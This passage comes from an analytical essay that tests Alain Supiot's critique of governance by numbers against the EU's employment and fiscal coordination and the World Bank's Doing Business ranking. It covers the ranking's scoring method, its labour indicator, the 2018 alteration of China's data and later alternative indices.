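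Effects on employment are harder to find. When the European Commission reviewed its own strategy's first five years, it could not isolate a significant effect on job creation or unemployment. In 2004 a group under the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok reported that the open method had fallen far short of expectations. By 2007 the Commission thought that earlier reforms partly explained the sustained employment gains among women and older workers. But national parliaments passed those reforms, and many had their own reasons, such as the cost of early retirement. If the method changed so little, it can hardly have forced national welfare systems into competition. Salais himself concedes that it had little influence compared with established national policies.

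### Limits that bind

The EU's fiscal rules have more force. Supiot dates European states' subjection to numerical objectives from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which led to limits of 3 per cent of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60 per cent for its debt. He thinks the fiscal treaty that took effect in January 2013 completed this process, and he calls its Article 3 a perfect model of governance by numbers. The article requires a balanced budget or a surplus, defines this in figures, and sets a timetable and an evaluation procedure. For most signatories, the figure is a deficit of at most 0.5 per cent of GDP, adjusted for the economic cycle. They also had to write the rule into national law, with a mechanism that automatically triggers a correction.

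Supiot puts employment comparison and fiscal limits under one name, but they are almost opposites in law. Employment targets cannot be enforced, while the deficit limit comes from a treaty that states have ratified, applies to all of them and can lead to a fine. By Supiot's own definitions, the deficit limit looks much like government by laws. His objection has to be that the rule is a number that experts calculate, and that correcting a breach takes a political choice about taxes and spending away from parliaments. That objection is serious, but it concerns what the rule requires and who applies it, so it does not show that law has given way to something else.

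In practice the limits have bound some states more than others. France and Germany broke the 3 per cent limit in the early 2000s, and in 2003 the Council suspended the procedure against them. In 2016 it set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. When a journalist asked Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, why France kept getting more time, he said it was because it was France. Greece, which needed loans, was not given the same leeway. Supiot could take this as evidence for his theory of allegiance, since a state's power counted for more than the rule. But it fits poorly with the idea that numbers govern, because in these cases governments overruled the number.

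### The method in 2026

The EU now coordinates budgets and employment in one yearly cycle, the European Semester. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on guidelines for the employment policies* (3 June 2026) still rests on Article 148 and still asks governments to take the guidelines into account. The Social Scoreboard, a set of indicators, tracks employment, skills and social conditions. Officials first use it to identify countries that may be falling behind, then examine those countries more closely. This is closer than a ranking to what Sabel and Zeitlin had in mind, because officials investigate further instead of judging a country by the figures alone.

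The main target for 2030 is for at least 78 per cent of people aged 20 to 64 to be in work. Eurostat put the rate at 75.8 per cent in 2024, 2.2 points short. This target is not comparable with the Lisbon target of 70 per cent, which counted people from age 15. France had argued unsuccessfully at the time for starting at 20, since a country that keeps its teenagers in education scores badly on the wider measure. Governments also set national targets that allow for their different starting points, much as CPB had proposed in 2009.

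The new target still counts a half-time job the same as a full-time one. The European Commission has responded to part of this criticism by adding job quality to the 2026 guidelines, and the committee of national employment officials is working out how to monitor it. Elected representatives have gained less. The European Parliament's *Guidelines for the employment policies of the Member States* (2025) notes that the Council must consult Parliament but need not follow its opinion.

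Money has changed the method more than new indicators have. A government has a much stronger reason to improve its score when it could lose money than when it risks only criticism in a report. In 2003 Salais observed that the EU had neither enough funds nor credible threats to make governments comply. From 2021 the EU paid governments from a large pandemic recovery fund when they met agreed milestones and targets, and their spending plans had to address the Council's recommendations. The European Commission now wants the employment guidelines to inform the national plans for EU funding after 2027.

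## What did the World Bank's Doing Business ranking do to the laws it measured?

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, cannot write a country's business law, but it tried to influence that law by ranking countries in its *Doing Business* report. It published 17 annual editions between 2003 and 2019, scoring countries on how cheap and simple their rules were for a local firm. From the 2006 edition onwards, it ranked all of them. Supiot sees the report as a guide to a market of legal rules.

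### From a statute to a rank

The Bank's staff compared the laws of 190 countries by starting with standard cases, such as a limited liability company of a given size in the country's largest business city. They asked local lawyers, accountants, freight forwarders and officials what that company would have to do, how long it would take and what it would cost. According to the Bank's *Doing Business 2020 data notes*, more than 15,000 experts answered for that edition. If their estimates of time differed, staff took the median. The Bank admitted that the standard case might not represent firms elsewhere in the country, and that the case assumed an owner who knew every requirement and wasted no time.

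Staff then converted each value into a score. The formula in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2019*, on a scale of 0 to 100, is:

score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here y is the country's value, and the Bank fixed the worst and best values for five years at a time. One indicator was the minimum capital that founders had to pay in to start a company. The best value was zero and the worst was 400 per cent of national income per head. A country that required 100 per cent scored 100 × (400 − 100) / (400 − 0), or 75. If its parliament abolished the requirement, the score rose to 100.

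Minimum capital made up a quarter of the score for starting a business, so the country gained 6.25 points on that topic. Its overall score, the average of ten topics, rose by 0.625 points. Even a gain that small could change a country's rank, since less than one point separated 85th place from 78th in the 2018 edition.

Legislators introduced minimum capital requirements to protect a company's creditors. The requirements may not protect them well, since the founders can spend the money soon after registering the company. But the Bank's staff did not have to consider whether the requirements protected creditors, because they always scored a lower requirement as better.

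The scores also reflected the written law more than firms' experience of it. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, cite a comparison of the Bank's figures with surveys of firms. Some firms in countries with poor marks for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries with good marks. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing a law that officials hardly applied.

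### Laws as products

Supiot's argument starts from the freedom of parties to an international contract to choose which country's law governs it. Once firms can move goods, factories and profits across borders, he argues, they can also choose among rules that were meant to bind everyone. He calls this law shopping. One of his examples is *Centros*, a 1999 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A Danish couple wanted to trade in Denmark, where a company needed 200,000 kroner of capital, so they registered theirs in England, which set no minimum. The Court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. The Danish rule remained in force, but founders could avoid it by registering in England.

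Customers in such a market need to compare the products. Supiot thinks the Bank met this need by ranking national laws for "consumers of legal rules" who want higher profits. He traces the underlying theory to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought competition selects among rules and practices more than among individuals. Countries with costly laws lose business and have to change them. The ranking treats a law as a burden on the firm that must obey it and leaves out the people the law protects.

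The comparison with natural selection is the weaker part of this argument, because what the Bank did looks more like planning than evolution. In Hayek's theory nobody decides in advance which rules are best, but the Bank's staff did decide and published the values.

The report's founders also had other motives. McCormack (2018), in *Why 'Doing Business' with the World Bank May Be Bad for You*, quotes one of them, the economist Simeon Djankov. Djankov had studied how overregulation wasted talent in centrally planned economies, and he was impressed by Hernando de Soto's finding that the cost of setting up a business in Peru shut out the poor. Supiot's argument leaves out people like the street trader in Lima who cannot afford to register. She cannot shop among legal systems, but a cheaper procedure might bring her under the protection of the one she has.

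The Bank also counted some legal protections as benefits, so Supiot's charge that it measured law only as a cost is not quite true. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, 62.5 per cent of the score came from measures such as time and cost, where less is better. Another 25.6 per cent came from the presence of certain legal or institutional features, and 11.9 per cent from outcomes. The features included rights for lenders and minority shareholders, so a government could gain points by adding law. The Bank also gave no extra credit for cutting taxes and contributions below 26.1 per cent of profit. A more accurate version of the charge is that the Bank counted protection for investors as a benefit and, in the years when it scored labour law, protection for employees as a cost.

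French lawyers had a different objection, to the Bank's treatment of civil law. McCormack traces the Bank's method to economists who argued in the 1990s that countries with common law, which judges develop case by case, performed better than those with civil-law codes, such as France. In 2006 the Association Henri Capitant, a society of civil-law jurists, published a reply, *Les droits de tradition civiliste en question*, which argued that the Bank had misunderstood the civil-law tradition and the laws it scored. In 2015 the Fondation pour le droit continental, which promotes civil law abroad, published its own index of legal certainty.

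The French lawyers had good reason to correct mistakes about French law, but by responding with an index of their own, they accepted that legal systems compete for customers. Supiot objects to the competition itself, which he wrote about in a 2005 article whose title translates as "Labour law traded on the market of norms".

### How the Bank scored employment protection

The Bank based its labour indicator on *The Regulation of Labor* (2004), by Juan Botero, Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer. They coded the employment, collective bargaining and social security laws of 85 countries. They found that countries with heavier labour regulation had lower labour force participation and higher unemployment, especially among the young.

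Deirdre McCann's *Labour law on the plateau* explains how the resulting Employing Workers indicator worked. Staff coded rules on hiring, working hours and redundancy, mostly as yes-or-no items, and averaged the results. A country did worse if it restricted fixed-term contracts or required long notice and high severance pay. In the 2014 data, a country could get the best mark for working hours even if its only limit on the working week was a day of rest. The Bank did not score the rights that the International Labour Organization (ILO) had declared fundamental in 1998, such as freedom of association and protection from forced labour, so neither banning unions nor protecting them raised a country's score.

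The ILO economists Janine Berg and Sandrine Cazes criticised the indicator in *Policymaking Gone Awry* (2008). They argued that the Bank misunderstood how the parts of a labour law system work together and neglected most of the benefits of regulation. Severance pay, for example, costs the employer money, but it also gives dismissed workers an income while they look for a suitable job. The indicator also left out protection that came from collective agreements instead of statutes.

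In *Labor Flexibility, Legal Reform and Economic Development*, Santos (2009) asks for whom the law is flexible. An employer who can change shifts at a day's notice has flexibility, but an employee who has to arrange childcare around those shifts has less. Santos wants researchers to examine what the law lets each side do and what happens in workplaces where nobody follows the labour code. He does not defend all existing labour law.

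The ILO and international trade unions pressed the Bank to drop the indicator, and the US Congress attached conditions to its funding for the Bank. In 2010 the Bank removed the indicator from the ranking and barred its staff from using it in other work, but continued to publish the data.

Supiot nevertheless wrote in 2013 that abolishing the legal protections of employees was one of the report's "primary objectives". The early editions partly support this claim. Hiring and firing was one of the five original topics, and Santos says the reports advised governments to strip down their labour regulations. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2017) quotes the 2004 edition as linking heavier regulation with inefficient public institutions.

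The Bank listed broader aims in that first edition. It wanted to create demand for reform, help governments design it, guide aid and let researchers test theories. The Bank did recommend weaker labour protection in the early years, but calling this a primary objective overstates the evidence in these texts. By 2013 the claim was also out of date. The Bank had removed the labour indicator, as Supiot mentions in a footnote, so a government could have repealed its entire labour code without rising in the ranking.

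### What governments did to climb

Georgia comes closest to the process Supiot describes. It rose from 100th place to 11th within a few years, and the geographer Sam Schueth traced how the ranking shaped its reforms, including those to labour law. Georgia's 2006 labour code let employers dismiss people without giving a reason if they paid a month's wages. Parliament restored some protection in 2013. But the government of 2006 already believed in free markets, so it might have passed much the same code without a ranking.

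Politicians elsewhere openly set targets for their countries' places in the ranking. Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and David Cameron wanted Britain in the top five. Doshi and colleagues quote an Indonesian minister who said that a regulation "was made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". The indicator had become the stated reason for a rule, which is the substitution Supiot warns about. In 2008 the Albanian government asked the Bank to review a draft law on investor protection, and Albania enacted it unanimously a month later.

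More than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 these countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere. They rose an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, against 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. But governments that set up such committees were probably already keener on reform.

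Researchers separately tested, across 134 countries, whether starting a business became easier at a faster rate after the Bank published full rankings in 2006. They measured the number of procedures, the days required, the cost and the minimum capital. After controlling for the economy, the political system and World Bank loans, they found that all four fell more after 2006. When they also accounted for the existing downward trend, they found a break only in procedures and cost. The immediate drop was about 2 per cent for procedures and 5 per cent for cost, and the statistical evidence for both was fairly weak. The Bank had gradually introduced scores and partial lists before 2006, which made a sudden break hard to detect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the ranking alone transformed business law.

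The researchers also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone saw the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed country. One group also read that it ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the 30th-place group was about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the 130th-place group. The group that saw no rank was about one point more willing than the 130th-place group and did not differ clearly from the 30th-place group, so most of the difference came from the low rank. Investors making real decisions know much more about a country, but governments had some reason to fear a low rank.

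The Bank counted 2,960 reforms in 184 countries over the last 11 editions of Doing Business, according to the Independent Evaluation Group. It also used the indicators in about 64 per cent of its country strategies between 2010 and 2020. A government that wanted the Bank's money or advice thus had reasons beyond its reputation to care about its ranking. The count does not show whether the ranking caused the reforms or whether people were better off afterwards.

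### How China kept 78th place

In June 2020 Bank employees reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, an internal review found that China should have fallen from 78th to 85th place in the 2018 edition and that Saudi Arabia should not have been the top improver in the 2020 edition.

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. According to the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), in October 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member states for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank for months. A manager had already approved the final text with China in 85th place. China's score had improved, but the countries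 near it had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president asked how adding Hong Kong's data would affect China's rank, and staff found that it would put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but applying the same change to other countries would have raised their scores too. Finally, a few of the report's leaders looked for changes to China's data that they could plausibly defend, and altered three entries. This added nearly a point to China's score and kept the country in 78th place.

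According to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with those about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and reaffirmed its confidence in her.

The Bank ended the Doing Business report on 16 September 2021. In its statement, the World Bank (2021) said that trust in its research was vital and promised a new approach to assessing the business climate. It did not say that ranking countries' laws had been a mistake.

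The scandal over false entries gives Supiot's main argument only limited support, because his objection also applies to accurate data. Auditors corrected the entries, but the corrected table still counted a minimum capital rule purely as a cost. Officials also set the number aside when it displeased a powerful state, as happened with the EU's deficit limit.

It better supports his demand for the adversarial principle. One of the three entries concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. The team first gave China partial credit for the law, then gave more to raise China's score. The team could defend the change because experts disagreed about the law's effect, which was a question of legal interpretation. A few managers settled that question privately, already knowing which answer they needed, whereas in a court both sides would have argued it and a judge would have given reasons.

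### Other ways to count laws

The Bank published a successor, Business Ready, in October 2024, covering 50 economies, and expanded it to about 100 in the 2025 edition. Business Ready has no overall ranking. On each of ten topics, countries get separate scores for their regulations, their public services and how well these work in practice. The Bank now surveys firms as well as experts. Labour is again one of the topics, and countries gain points for protecting workers, such as through safety rules or unemployment insurance, as well as for letting employers adjust. These changes answer much of Berg and Cazes's criticism. However, anyone can still sort the countries by score, and the Bank still decides how much weight to give a worker's safety relative to an employer's freedom to dismiss.

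Simon Deakin, a labour lawyer at Cambridge, codes labour laws numerically for a different purpose. He and his colleagues built an index of 40 indicators that starts in 1970 and now covers 117 countries. A higher score means more protection for workers. The coders include collective agreements where these take the place of a statute, and publish their reasons so that others can dispute a score. In a 2019 study of these countries, Deakin and his co-authors found that stronger employment protection was associated with slightly higher employment and lower unemployment, roughly the opposite of what Botero and his co-authors had reported. Deakin also thinks labour law is part of how the market works, and rejects the assumption that it is an outside burden on a market that would otherwise run by itself.

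Deakin's index scores laws without treating them as costs or products. Without such work, defenders of labour law would have had little with which to counter the Bank's statistics. Supiot could reply that if a right is defended by its effect on employment, a later study could undermine it. If new data showed that protection against unfair dismissal reduced employment, an economist might recommend abolishing it, whereas Supiot thinks some protections follow from human dignity and need no such proof. The two positions are compatible as long as people use statistics to help choose rules and don't treat them as the reason workers have rights at all.

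In *Gouverner par les standards et les indicateurs* (2014), edited with Arnaud Van Waeyenberge, the Belgian legal philosopher Benoît Frydman argues that because indicators already act as norms, lawyers should study them as such instead of dismissing them as mere technique. Lawyers can then look for ways to hold the people who make indicators to legal standards, such as a duty to give reasons and submit to review.

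Frydman's proposal would have required an independent reviewing body for *Doing Business*, as well as better auditing. The Bank accepted challenges to its data by email, and governments sent 121 queries while staff prepared the 2020 edition, but there was no independent body to rule on them. A Georgian worker whose employer dismissed her without a reason under the 2006 code could not have asked anyone outside the Bank to review its decision to count her protection as a cost. The proposal would be hard to carry out because international organisations are generally immune from national courts, so the Bank's member states would probably have to create the reviewing body themselves.
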